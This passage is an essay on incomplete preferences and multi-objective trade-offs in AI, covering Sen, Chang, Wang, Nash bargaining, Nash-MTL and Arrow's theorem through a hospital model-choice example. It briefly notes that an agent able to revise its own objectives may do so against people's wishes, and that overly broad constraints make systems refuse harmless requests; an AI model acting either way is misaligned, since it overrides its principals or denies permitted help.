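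Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok avoided this in 2004 by using a set of functions, $U$, instead of one:

$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \ge u(B) \text{ for every } u \in U$$

If $A$ is a gamble, $u(A)$ is its expected utility. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* explains that the functions can represent all the ways of completing the chooser's preferences without changing existing ones. The chooser prefers one option to another when every function ranks it higher, is indifferent when every function ranks them equally, and has no preference when the functions rank them differently.

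Suppose the hospital uses weighted totals and accepts any weather weight $w$ from 0.45 to 0.55, with the rest of the weight on language. Its value exchange rate then ranges from about 0.82 to about 1.22 weather points per language point. In the table, P+ is P with one more point on weather, and X is a new balanced model.

| Model | Weather | Language | Total at $w=0.45$ | Total at $w=0.55$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
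| P | 90 | 40 | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| P+ | 91 | 40 | 62.95 | 68.05 |
| R | 40 | 90 | 67.5 | 62.5 |
| X | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Q | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Each total changes steadily between the two weights, so checking the ends is enough. Q beats every other model at both ends, so the hospital prefers it. P+ beats P at both ends. But R beats P+ at one end and loses to it at the other, so those two are unranked despite the extra point of weather.

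A larger improvement in P would make the hospital prefer it to R. If P scored 50 on language instead of 40, its totals would be 68 and 72, which would be enough. A score of 49 would fall just short.

### Optimal and maximal options

If the hospital can get Q, it has an easy decision. Suppose the supplier withdraws Q and leaves the other four.

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished between an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every available alternative, and a *maximal* option, which is one the chooser prefers no available alternative to. If the chooser's preferences are complete, the same options are optimal and maximal. The hospital now has no optimal model. Neither P+ nor R is at least as good as the other. But P+, R and X are all maximal, and only P is not, because the hospital prefers P+ to it.

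Sen illustrated the point with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better. Either haystack was maximal, and starving was worse than both. A chooser who insists on an optimal option may therefore end up with a worse outcome than any maximal option would have given.

Maximality also rules out more models than domination does. P+, Q and R are all on the Pareto frontier, but Q was the only maximal model while it was available. This is possible because maximality uses whatever preferences the hospital has in addition to the scores, which alone determine the frontier.

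X is a more doubtful case. It is maximal, but like U in the previous section, it is not the best model at any weight, since P or R always has a total of at least 65. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, under which an option is acceptable only if at least one of the chooser's utility functions ranks it highest. This rule excludes X, which Sen's rule allows. A hospital that wants an adequate score on both tests may prefer Sen's rule, but it could also take that preference as a sign that weighted totals don't describe what it wants.

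### Swapping downhill

Choosing any maximal option can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose the hospital runs P+, and a supplier offers to swap it for R. The hospital accepts, since it doesn't prefer P+ to R. The supplier then offers P in exchange for R, and the hospital accepts again, since it doesn't prefer R to P. It now has P, which is one point worse than P+ and no better in any respect. The supplier can then sell P+ back to the hospital and repeat the swaps, a cycle philosophers call a *money pump*.

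Money pumps are better known as an argument against circular preferences, like the ones between the three flats. Someone with circular preferences wants to make every swap. The hospital has no preference for or against either of its two swaps, so it could refuse both without going against any of its preferences.

In Johan Gustafsson's version, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the hospital knows from the start that it can keep P+, or give it up and then choose between R and P, so the result can't be blamed on a surprise second offer. Because R and P are unranked, the hospital's preferences permit choosing P. They also permit giving up P+, since the hospital might then choose R. It can therefore end up with P, knowing that it could have kept P+, without making any choice that its preferences forbid. Gustafsson takes this to count against having incomplete preferences at all.

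One reply is to add a rule against taking anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Elliott Thornley relies on this rule in *There are no coherence theorems*. A hospital that gave up P+ for R would then have to refuse P, which is worse than P+.

The rule never blocks a swap that the hospital wants to make. If P+ were better than some new offer, and the new offer were better than R, then P+ would be better than R, which it isn't. So a hospital that follows the rule avoids the pump without having to act against its preferences.

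The objection is that its choices now depend on the past. Imagine two hospitals that both run R and have the same preferences. One used to run P+, and the other has always run R. When the supplier offers P, the first must refuse and the second may accept, although both face the same two futures. Gustafsson argues that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the chooser can still reach. On that view, the model the first hospital used to run is irrelevant, like money already spent on a failed project.

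The comparison with wasted money is not quite fair. People who put more money into a failing project because of what they have already spent are choosing an option they would otherwise think worse. The hospital uses its history only to choose between two options that its preferences already allow. A practical drawback is that the hospital has to keep a record of everything it has turned down. As the record grows, the hospital's behaviour may also become hard to distinguish from that of a hospital that preferred R all along.

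### Two boxes and a coin

When the chooser is also uncertain, two seemingly obvious principles can conflict even in a single choice. Caspar Hare discovered this problem, known as *opaque sweetening*, and Doody illustrates it with two holidays. You have no preference between a skiing trip and a beach trip, and an extra $20 with either one wouldn't change that. Someone has tossed a fair coin to decide which trip's voucher goes in which of two closed boxes, then added $20 to the larger box.

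| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

One argument for preferring the larger box is that, before anyone added the money, both boxes offered the same prizes with the same chances, so it seems that you should have been indifferent between them. The money makes the larger box better than it was, however the coin landed. If two options are equally good, anything better than one is better than the other, so you should prefer the larger box. Every utility function in the set representation also gives the larger box a higher expected utility.

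But if the coin landed heads, the choice is between skiing with $20 and the beach, and you don't prefer skiing with $20. If it landed tails, you don't prefer the beach with $20 to skiing. You know that, either way, you don't prefer what is in the larger box to what is in the other, so it is hard to see how rationality could require you to take the larger box.

As Doody reports, Hare cautiously sides with the first argument. Every reason for taking the regular box applies equally well to the larger one, which also has $20 in it. Miriam Schoenfield takes the other side. She worries that the first argument imposes requirements beyond what people care about, which is getting something valuable.

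Doody describes a case that is harder for Hare's side. You can pay $2.50 to get the larger box for certain, or you can roll a die. If you roll a 1, you get the regular box, and on any other roll you get the larger box free. Either way, you have an even chance of each holiday. Paying leaves you with $17.50 on top of the holiday, while rolling leaves you with about $16.67 on average. Someone who considers only the prizes and their chances therefore has to pay the $2.50.

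But if you roll the die, you have a five in six chance of getting exactly what you would have paid for, plus $2.50. On a roll of 1 you get the other holiday without any money, which you don't regard as worse. Paying can't get you anything you prefer, and it will probably get you something you like less.

Doody shows that the first argument's conclusion follows from assumptions that are harder to deny, despite this apparently good reason to reject the argument. Suppose you hold the regular box, which gives you the beach trip on heads and the skiing trip on tails. One button moves the skiing trip from tails to heads. You should be indifferent about pushing it, because heads and tails are equally likely. A second button moves the beach trip from heads to tails, and you should be indifferent about that too. Pushing both gives you the contents of the larger box without the $20.

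You never had to compare skiing with the beach. But the argument assumes that having one trip doesn't change the value of the other, and that two steps between equally good options never add up to a gain or a loss. The second assumption is a form of transitivity. Doody thinks anyone who wants to let the die decide should consider giving up assumptions of this kind, even though this may expose them to money pumps.

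*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) agrees with Hare about the boxes but looks for what is right in the opposing view. It defends a weaker principle, *Negative Dominance*. One gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's, even if those two outcomes come from different results of the coin flip. The larger box passes this test because skiing with $20 is better than skiing alone.

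The hospital's set of utility functions fails this condition. A coin toss between P and R has an expected total of 65 at every weight from 0.45 to 0.55, while X has a total of 64, so the toss scores higher than X on every function. The hospital would therefore choose the toss over X even though it prefers neither P nor R to X.

This conflict could not happen if the hospital had a single weight, because it would then prefer P or R to X. Someone who finds Negative Dominance obvious can use the conflict as an argument for complete preferences. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) instead explores keeping preferences incomplete and giving up the independence axiom. That would also mean giving up the rule that the hospital must judge a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes.

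### Picking and committing

None of these rules determines whether the hospital should run P+ or R. The hospital could just pick one, for instance by tossing a coin. Since neither is better, it makes no mistake either way.

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, thinks this is wrong for options that are on a par, which she calls *hard choices*. She thinks the way the options relate never permits a coin toss in a hard choice, though it always does when people don't know which option is better, can't compare them, or face a vague word. There can still be outside reasons to toss a coin in a hard choice, such as saving time.

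Chang's alternative is *commitment*. In an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she describes someone choosing between law and philosophy. When the reasons that the careers themselves provide don't settle the choice, the person can commit to philosophy, and the commitment creates a new reason to be a philosopher. The person can also *drift* into whichever career offers less resistance, which she says would be a shame.

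On Chang's account, committing to an option can make it the right choice only when the options are already on a par. The hospital therefore couldn't justify preferring P to P+ by committing to P.

It is less clear what is wrong with tossing a coin. The patients get the same forecasts and translations from R whether the hospital chose it by coin toss or after careful reflection. Wang thinks whether a coin toss is appropriate depends on the stakes. It seems fine to him for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but out of place for Sartre's student, whose decision would partly determine who he became.

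Commitment may matter more for later choices, because a hospital that committed to R has a reason to refuse when the supplier offers P. This could explain why the hospital's history should affect its choices. A hospital that tossed a coin lacks that reason, so it needs a separate rule to avoid the money pump.

None of this provides an exchange rate that is independent of the chooser. Another hospital with the same patients could have committed to P+, and on Chang's view neither hospital would have made a mistake. Her account explains how a chooser can come to have a reason to pick one option, but under it step 5 still holds for options that are on a par.

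### Whether AI agents can recognise a hard choice

Wang applies the term "hard choice" more widely, to any pair of unranked options, and argues that current AI agents can't recognise one, which he calls the *Identification Problem*. Agents with several objectives usually either combine them into one score or list the Pareto frontier. A single score makes any two options either ranked or equal, so it can't represent options that are neither. A frontier leaves too many options unranked. It contains both P and T, although almost anyone who cares about both tasks prefers T, and it would also contain two models that the hospital regarded as exactly equal.

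Signs of hesitation don't help much either, because an agent that gives two actions a probability of one half each may lack information, or the actions may be equally good.

Language models are a harder case for Wang's argument because they can readily describe a choice as hard and explain why. He replies that a model recommending Lisbon is predicting text, not weighing its own interest in seafood and good weather. Developers could in theory train a model to predict which choices people find hard. But records of people's choices rarely show whether they had a preference, and most people have never learned to distinguish two equally good options from two that are unequal but where neither is better.

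He gives three reasons why this matters:

- *Blockage.* Ethicists might agree, with complete certainty, that several ways of weighting efficiency and fairness are acceptable. An agent with one fixed set of weights can't represent what they agree on.
- *Untrustworthiness.* If Sartre's student had found his decision easy, we would think something was wrong with him, and we may feel the same about an agent that never finds a choice hard.
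- *Unreliability.* Someone who goes to Lisbon may have preferred it, picked it at random, or come to prefer it after long thought. An agent that learns from the trip alone can't tell which.

Wang points out that people have relied for decades on ordinary software, which has never recognised hard choices. He thinks the problem becomes more serious as agents become more general and less supervised. The argument about trust is the weakest of the three. A student who feels no conflict seems to lack affection for his mother or concern for his country, but people don't expect a route planner to have such feelings.

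The claim that optimisers are structurally unable to recognise such choices is also too strong if it covers every possible design. In the set representation, two options are unranked exactly when the functions disagree about which is better, and a computer can check for that disagreement.

Wang suggests a remedy of this kind, an *ensemble*, in which an agent contains several reward models with slightly different weights and acts on a preference only when all the models agree on it. He takes the idea from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members each hold one acceptable ranking. With one model at a weight of 0.45 and another at 0.55, the hospital's agent would choose Q. It would report P+ and R as a hard choice even with the one-point improvement.

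The ensemble replaces one disputed number with two. When P's language score rose to 50, the agent with weights of 0.45 and 0.55 preferred it to R. If the lower weight were 0.44, P would total 67.6 against R's 68, and the choice would be hard again. Somebody has to set the limits of the acceptable weights, and there is probably no correct answer to the second decimal place.

The reports are also ambiguous. Engineers already use ranges of weights when they think one weight is correct but don't know which. Wang insists that his ensemble is different because it assumes that no single set of weights is correct, even when nothing is uncertain. But the two kinds of agent could do the same calculation and give the same output, so they would differ only in how people interpret it. Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and has not tested whether it is practical. He expects it to be slower and more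 expensive than using one score.

### What a machine should do next

Wang argues that an agent that recognises a hard choice can ask a person or pick at random, but can't resolve the choice. He calls this inability the Resolution Problem. He uses "resolve" to mean forming a preference through deliberation, without learning any new facts. People do this by reconsidering what they want. Some AI systems can modify their own reward models, but only within a learning process that people designed for their own purposes.

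Wang relies on the judgement of experts and doesn't claim to prove that no agent can do this. His conclusion also depends largely on his definition, which excludes randomisation and switching to a single score because it requires the agent itself to change while deliberating.

Wang is undecided about whether anyone should build agents that can resolve hard choices. One reason to build them is accountability. A coin toss breaks the link between an agent's internal state and what it does, so if we ever want to hold agents responsible for these decisions, they would have to resolve them, though he notes that most philosophers seem sceptical about holding machines responsible at all. But an agent that can revise its objectives may revise them in ways that people don't want, and its decisions would be even harder to interpret. People may also wish to keep some decisions about values for themselves.

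That last point seems decisive for the hospital. The agent is choosing on the hospital's behalf, so it should use the balance the hospital wants between forecasts and translations. If the agent developed its own preference between P+ and R, it would settle a question nobody had asked it to settle.

Chang draws a similar conclusion and bases her proposal for AI design on it. She told Cherwell that AI systems are designed to treat one of two options as better unless the two are equal, so they force an answer in hard choices. She wants machines to detect these choices and hand them to people, who can then commit to an option.

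*The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project led by Chang to try this out in simplified models. In recruitment, the system would flag two candidates who are on a par, and the hiring committee would decide what mattered most. The committee's answer would affect both this appointment and how the system ranks later candidates. The team is also developing an app that asks people about a personal decision, takes them through the values at stake and invites them to commit.

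Cherwell's interviewer objected that a system without this ability would go wrong only in hard choices. Chang answered with the example of parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice may be good, but the child ends up living the life the parents had in mind. This reply is persuasive for careers and marriages, but less so for a hospital's choice of forecasting model, where nobody's identity is at stake.

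Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, objects that deep learning systems already weigh many complex possibilities, as people do, and that it is unclear which human values Chang has in mind. His first point doesn't fully answer her argument, because a system can weigh many considerations and still give each option a single score, which can't represent parity. His second point is harder to answer, because a machine can't identify a choice as hard without information about what matters in it.

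Wang also says that Chang doesn't specify which kinds of AI she means, or explain why machines must recognise hard choices when older software never had to. Her theory is about how people respond to reasons, and he doubts that current AI systems respond to reasons at all. He also thinks asking a person is often impractical. For example, a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to the driver would be pointless and dangerous.

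The practical part of Chang's proposal may not need her theory of parity. A system that flagged every pair of options with conflicting totals would send P+ and R to the hospital's committee whether they were on a par, incomparable or only vaguely ranked. The theory matters more afterwards because, on Chang's view, the committee's commitment gives the hospital a new reason, which the system should take into account from then on.

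Suppose the committee commits to language, and the system narrows the range of weather weights to between 0.45 and 0.49. R now beats P+ at every weight in the range. The system will also favour language over weather in many later choices that it would once have flagged, without showing them to the committee. If the first hard choice had come up during a flood, the committee might have committed to weather, and the system would then have favoured weather in those later choices. Chang wants a system's values to develop through people's commitments, so she could accept this result. It would also affect the hospital's patients, although they made no commitment.

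## Methods that settle trade-offs without a common unit

A hospital committee that doesn't want to prioritize either weather or language could look for a rule to choose a model. Economists, engineers and philosophers have studied several rules that work without a common unit. Each requires an input besides the test scores, such as the list of models for sale, the hospital's current system or a minimum acceptable score, and changing that input can change which model is chosen.

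### Rescaling the scores

As the first section showed, adding up raw scores gives a winner that depends on the units. For example, Q wins with equal weights, but multiplying every language score by ten makes R win.

*Range normalisation* removes this effect. It gives the worst available score on each test a 0 and the best a 1, and places the other scores in between:

$$\tilde f_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x) - \min f_i}{\max f_i - \min f_i}$$

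Multiplying every language score by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by ten, so the result stays the same. But the result now depends on which models are for sale. Suppose a supplier adds model Z, which scores 0 on weather and 92 on language, so hardly anyone who needs both would buy it.

| Model | Weather | Language | Raw sum | Sum with language × 10 | Normalised sum without Z | Normalised sum with Z |
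|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 40 | 130 | 490 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Q | 70 | 70 | 140 | 770 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| R | 40 | 90 | 130 | 940 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Z | 0 | 92 | 92 | 920 | – | 1.00 |

Adding Z makes R win. Without Z, the scores on both tests span 50 points, so the rule gives a weather point and a language point equal weight. Z widens the weather range to 90 points but the language range to only 52. A language point is then worth 90/52, or about 1.73, weather points, and R overtakes Q at 1.5. A supplier who wanted to sell R could get this result just by adding Z to the catalogue.

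*Variance normalisation* divides each score by the standard deviation of all the scores on that test. In a long list, one odd model affects the standard deviation less than it affects the range. But in this short list, adding Z raises the value of a language point from 1 weather point to about 1.62, and R wins again.

The committee could avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance. For weather, 0 could mean a forecast that always gives the seasonal average, and 100 the best forecast that meteorologists think possible. New models would then not change the scale. But, as in Keeney and Raiffa's interviews, the committee would still have to decide how much the full range on one test is worth relative to the full range on the other.

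### Multiplying the gains

The mathematician John Nash studied a similar problem in the early 1950s. Two people have to agree on one of several outcomes, and each measures the outcomes on a private scale that can't be compared with the other's. If they fail to agree, they both get a fallback called the *disagreement point*. Nash's solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains over the fallback:

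$$u^* = \arg\max_{u \in U} \prod_i (u_i - d_i), \quad \text{with } u_i > d_i \text{ for every } i$$

Here $U$ is the set of attainable outcomes, $u_i$ is the value of an outcome to person $i$, and $d_i$ is the value of the fallback to that person. To apply the rule to models, we replace the two people with weather and language. If the hospital starts with nothing, the fallback is (0, 0) and the gains equal the scores, so Q wins, as it did when we multiplied the scores in the first section.

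Adding 100 to every weather score doesn't change the winner under Nash's rule, because the fallback also rises by 100 and the gains over it stay the same. It can change the winner if we simply multiply the scores.

Nash arrived at the product by listing four conditions that a solution should meet:

- No other attainable outcome dominates it.
- Swapping the two people's positions swaps their results, so the rule favours neither of them.
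- Removing outcomes that the rule didn't choose leaves the choice unchanged.
- Changing the unit or the zero point of either scale leaves the choice unchanged.

Only the product rule meets all four conditions when the set of outcomes is convex. Take the outcome with the largest product and rescale both gains so that each equals 1 there. No attainable pair of gains can add up to more than 2, because moving slightly towards such a pair would raise the product. If every pair adding up to 2 or less were attainable, the first two conditions would require gains of 1 and 1. By the third condition, removing the unattainable pairs doesn't change which outcome is chosen, and by the fourth, neither does undoing the rescaling. A short list like P, Q and R isn't convex, so the proof doesn't rule out other rules there, but the hospital can still use the product rule.

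The third condition protects the hospital from the effect of adding Z to the list. Z's weather gain is 0, so its product is also 0, and adding it can't make R beat Q.

The result now depends on the starting point. Suppose the hospital already has a translation system that scores 60 but no forecasts, so it starts from (0, 60). P is ruled out because it would make translation worse. Q gains 70 on forecasts and 10 on translation, for a product of 700. R gains 40 and 30, for a product of 1,200, so the hospital chooses R. By the same calculation, a hospital that started from (60, 0) would choose P.

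Giving more to the side with the better fallback makes some sense between people. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) notes that players can strengthen their position by improving their fallback, and someone who loses little if the talks fail can hold out for more. But an objective such as language can't hold out for more, and it is hard to see why a hospital with decent translations and no forecasts should put more weight on translation than a hospital that has neither.

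The rule also sets an exchange rate, since for small changes, maximising the product means treating a 1 per cent change in one gain as worth the same as a 1 per cent change in the other. With gains measured from (0, 0), moving from Q to R would lower the weather score by 43 per cent and raise the language score by 29 per cent, an average change of −7 per cent. Moving from Q to P would give the same average.

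Someone who disagrees with equal treatment can use a version with weights, which Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977. As *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) explains, it maximises

$$\sum_i p_i \log(u_i - d_i)$$

where the weights $p_i$ are positive and add up to 1. Equal weights give Nash's original solution. Starting from (0, 0), P wins when the weight on weather is above about 0.69 and R wins when it is below about 0.31.

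Equal weights also depend on how someone divides the objectives. If the hospital replaced its language test with separate tests of reading, writing and translation, and each model had the same score on all three, R would beat Q by 29 million to 24 million. In a negotiation the number of people is clear, but nothing in the models determines whether language counts as one objective or three.

### Bargaining at every training step

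Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, use Nash's rule to train a network on several tasks at once. Their method, Nash-MTL, takes the gradient $g_i$ of each task's loss and treats every training step as a new negotiation. The fallback is to leave the parameters as they are. The possible agreements are all changes $\Delta\theta$ up to a fixed length, and task $i$'s gain is $g_i^\top \Delta\theta$, which is roughly how much the step would lower its loss. The best step is a weighted sum of the gradients:

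$$\Delta\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{g_i^\top \Delta\theta}$$

A task gets a larger weight when the other tasks' gradients conflict with its own, and a smaller one when they align with it. With two tasks, the method is equivalent to rescaling both gradients to the same length and adding them. If Dreamer's image gradient were a hundred times as long as its reward gradient, the image gradient would get a hundredth of the reward gradient's weight.

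Navon and colleagues consider three of Nash's four conditions natural for training. The exception is the condition about units, which they keep because one large gradient could otherwise dominate. The condition that tasks be treated equally seems at least as questionable, since a user may care much more about one task than another.

Nash's conditions apply to each training step, not to the finished network. The researchers prove that training approaches the Pareto frontier when every loss is convex. For ordinary networks, they prove only that it approaches a point where no small change would improve every task. Neither result determines which point on the frontier the network reaches, and that can depend on its initial parameters.

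*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) uses a different fallback. The method first assigns each objective its own block of parameters and trains until, approximately, no objective's loss can be lowered by changing its block alone. Bargaining starts from that point.

Navon and colleagues tested Nash-MTL on four benchmarks. It succeeded 91 per cent of the time on ten simulated robot tasks, compared with 49 per cent for a plain shared network and 90 per cent for ten separate networks. On a set of indoor images, it did 4 per cent better on average than separate networks. It did 62 per cent worse than separate networks when predicting 11 properties of molecules, but simply adding up the losses did 178 per cent worse than separate networks.

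On the robot tasks, the method took 40.7 seconds per episode, compared with 7.3 for the plain shared network. Updating the weights only once every 100 steps cut this to 7.9 seconds but lowered the success rate to 87 per cent.

The Nash-MTL paper combines each method's results across tasks in two ways: the average percentage change in performance relative to separate networks for each task, and the method's average rank. On a set of street scenes, the two measures disagreed. Nash-MTL had the best average rank, but a method that weights tasks by their uncertainty had a smaller average loss of performance (5.9 per cent against 6.8). Nash-MTL was better on three of the four measurements and clearly worse on the fourth, the relative error in judging distance. Choosing between the two methods therefore means trading some measurements off against others, which is the kind of problem the methods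 were designed to settle.

Part of Nash-MTL's advantage probably comes from correcting differences in scale. Minimising the sum of the logarithms of the losses also corrects these differences, but it ignores how the gradients interact. HarmonyDream's weights would minimise the same sum if they weren't adjusted for stability. In the molecule test, minimising the sum of logarithms did 78 per cent worse than separate networks, which was better than most of the elaborate methods but not as good as Nash-MTL.

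Later work has been less favourable to specialised methods. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that weighted sums with suitable weights could match them on various language and vision tasks, and warned that researchers had often compared new methods with poorly tuned alternatives. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) tried 20 sets of fixed weights on street scenes. The shared network was 1.4 per cent better on average than separate networks with the best set, but 10.6 per cent worse with equal weights. Good weights tended to give the tasks gradients of similar length, which Nash-MTL does automatically for two tasks.

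Searching for weights takes many training runs, but developers may be able to search on a small network and reuse the result. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* found that the best weights stayed similar across networks of different depths and widths. For one pair of image collections, the best weight was always between 0.2 and 0.4. The search still needs a measure of success, and *AutoScale* again used an average of percentage changes.

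Results with language models are mixed. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared nine methods, including Nash-MTL, for training models to answer mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell under Nash-MTL and nearly every other method, while brevity and clarity improved. With a newer 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Nash-MTL improved all three, but a plain weighted sum did not.

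Many of these methods use a combined score. According to Lu and Jiang, a small training step improves an objective if answers with a higher combined score also tend to do better on that objective. For example, if the model's short answers are more often wrong, and brevity is easy to learn, the combined score can rise while accuracy falls. Lu and Jiang also found that the outcome depended heavily on which model they trained, so a bargaining rule that protects every task in theory may not do so in practice.

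Simpler changes may make Nash-MTL more reliable. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) reports that rescaling the weights $\alpha_i$ to sum to 1 made training much more stable.

### Using only the order of the models

Percentages and starting points could be avoided by a rule that uses only the order in which each test ranks the models. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can meet four modest conditions. His theorem is about combining voters' rankings of candidates, but it applies equally well to objectives that rank models. Suppose there are at least two objectives and at least three models, and a rule has to turn the separate rankings into one overall ranking, with ties allowed. The conditions are:

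- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives an overall ranking for every possible combination of separate rankings.
- *Pareto*: if every objective ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two models depends only on how each objective orders those two.
- *No dictator*: there is no single objective whose preferences always prevail, whatever the other objectives favour.

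Familiar rules each break at least one of these. Suppose we add up each model's places in the two rankings, and the lowest total wins. P, Q and R tie on 4, because their order on one test is the reverse of their order on the other. If we add S, which comes just below Q on both tests, Q stays on 4 and beats P and R, which rise to 5. This breaks independence, because adding S has changed how Q compares with P. Majority voting among the objectives respects independence but can go in a circle, as it did with the three flats, so it doesn't always give a ranking.

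Independence is a demanding condition when the rule uses only rankings. Compared with P, model T is one point worse at weather and 49 points better at language. A model that scored 41 on both tests would be 49 points worse than P at weather and one point better at language. In both comparisons, P ranks higher on weather and the other model ranks higher on language, so the rule has to give the same result. But almost anyone who cared about both tasks would prefer T to P, and P to the model that scored 41 on both.

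Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when each objective has its own numerical scale showing the size of differences, if nothing connects the scales. The rule also needs a way to compare a difference on one scale with a difference on another. Nash's rule gets this from its starting point, the fallback. But that means using a third option to compare P with Q, which Arrow's independence condition forbids.

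### Choosing between scientific theories

Philosophers of science have disputed whether Arrow's theorem applies to choices between theories. Thomas Kuhn argued in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) that scientists judge theories by at least five shared values: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He held that these values don't fix a single method for choosing a theory, so two scientists can accept all five and still reasonably disagree.

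One reason is that each value is imprecise. Kuhn's example is the simplicity of two systems, that of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, and that of Ptolemy, who put the Earth there. Neither was simpler to calculate with, since finding a planet's position took about as much work in both. But Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of its motion, while Ptolemy needed two. The other reason is that the values can conflict, and scientists give them different weights.

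Samir Okasha compared choosing between theories with Arrow's problem in a 2011 paper in *Mind*. If the values are treated as voters and the theories as candidates, Arrow's theorem seems to imply that no acceptable method of choosing exists. This goes further than Kuhn, who thought that many methods were acceptable and that none could be singled out. It would strengthen Kuhn's case against a uniquely correct choice, but it would also contradict his view that scientists who weight the values differently can all choose well.

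Okasha thought that scientists could avoid this problem by using more information than rankings provide, as Sen had proposed for voting. Statisticians already do something like this when they trade a model's fit against its simplicity. Under Hirotugu Akaike's criterion, for example, adding a parameter is worthwhile only if it raises the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the data by more than 1. This exact exchange rate between fit and simplicity comes from an aim they both serve, predicting new data, much as the number of levers lifted gave the robot's owner a rate between pictures and rewards.

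Jacob Stegenga replied in the same journal in 2015 that this solution is unconvincing for theory choice in general. Scientists rarely have a numerical measure of scope or fruitfulness, let alone one they can compare with accuracy. The weather and language examples are better placed because both have numerical scores, but the hospital has no aim comparable to predicting new data that could be used to calculate an exchange rate.

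Michael Morreau, also writing in 2015, rejected the condition of unrestricted domain. Voters can rank candidates in any order, but the ranking of theories by simplicity depends on their content, so new evidence can't reverse it. A method for choosing theories therefore doesn't need to handle every combination of rankings, and without that requirement Arrow's proof fails. Many methods may then be acceptable, as Kuhn thought.

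Morreau's reply works for a fixed list of theories, but it is less helpful for designing a rule that will be used to rank world models for years. The scores of P, Q and R are fixed too, but next year's models could come in almost any order on the two tests, and the rule will have to rank them.

### Thresholds and strict priorities

A committee could also set a minimum language score and choose the model with the highest weather score among those that meet it. The minimum is in language points, so the committee would never need to compare those with weather points. But the minimum still determines how much weather performance the committee gives up for language, as an exchange rate would. With a minimum of 40 the committee gets P, with any minimum from 41 to 70 it gets Q, and with any from 71 to 90 it gets R. Raising the minimum from 70 to 71 lowers the chosen model's weather score by 30 points.

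Giving weather strict priority over language, as one hospital did with lives over comfort, removes the need to choose a cut-off. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except the one against dictators. But it ranks P above T, which gives up 49 points of language for one of weather. It is also very sensitive to measurement error, since a difference of a tenth of a point on the weather test makes the language scores irrelevant.

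These rules are easier to defend when one objective protects something that people think nobody should trade away. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that an AI assistant should not violate somebody's privacy because the resulting answer would be more helpful. They accept that a single score can work when objectives are measurable, commensurable and stable, and when trading one for another is legitimate. Otherwise, they propose removing unacceptable actions first and choosing among the rest:

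$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{ok}}(c) = \{a : a \text{ meets every constraint active in } c\}, \qquad a^* \in \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{ok}}(c)} U(a, c)$$

Here $c$ is the context, $a$ is a possible action, and $U$ scores ordinary preferences such as clarity and style. If no action meets the constraints, or the system can't tell which constraints apply, it may have to ask a question, refuse or hand the decision to a person.

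The context matters because a user might ask for a summary of a document they wrote themselves or of one containing someone else's medical data. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the possible actions have the same scores in two such cases, but the right choice differs, no weighted sum of those scores can get both cases right. The same is true of any rule that uses only the scores, including one with thresholds, because it will treat the two cases alike. As they acknowledge, a single score can be adequate once it accounts for whatever makes the cases different.

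They offer a framework but haven't tested a complete system. They warn that overly broad constraints will make a system refuse harmless requests, while overly narrow ones will fail to protect people. A system may also misjudge which constraints apply to an unfamiliar request. They leave largely open who should have the authority to set the constraints.

A threshold could come from an organisation's current practice. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue that a model used by a public institution doesn't have to be perfect, only better than current practice. They describe a system meant to reduce the number of people held in jail before trial. Its evaluators compared it with the court service's existing method of setting priorities, and the system produced a smaller and more equitable jail population.

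If a hospital now uses S, which scores 60 on both tests, this standard selects Q, because only Q beats S on both. If the hospital's current model scores 35 on both, P, Q and R all pass, and the standard doesn't choose among them. De Unánue and Sobrino regard thresholds and objectives as political decisions that belong to the people affected, not to technicians.

### Weights that come from selection

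A balance between objectives can also emerge without anyone choosing weights or thresholds, if people keep using the systems they like and drop the others. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this with a population of copies of one AI agent. Each copy either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action produce $m$ new copies, and the rest produce none.

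Suppose the environment rewards the task in a share $p$ of generations, and a share $f$ of the copies choose the task. The population's long-run growth rate is

$$p \log(mf) + (1-p)\log\bigl(m(1-f)\bigr)$$

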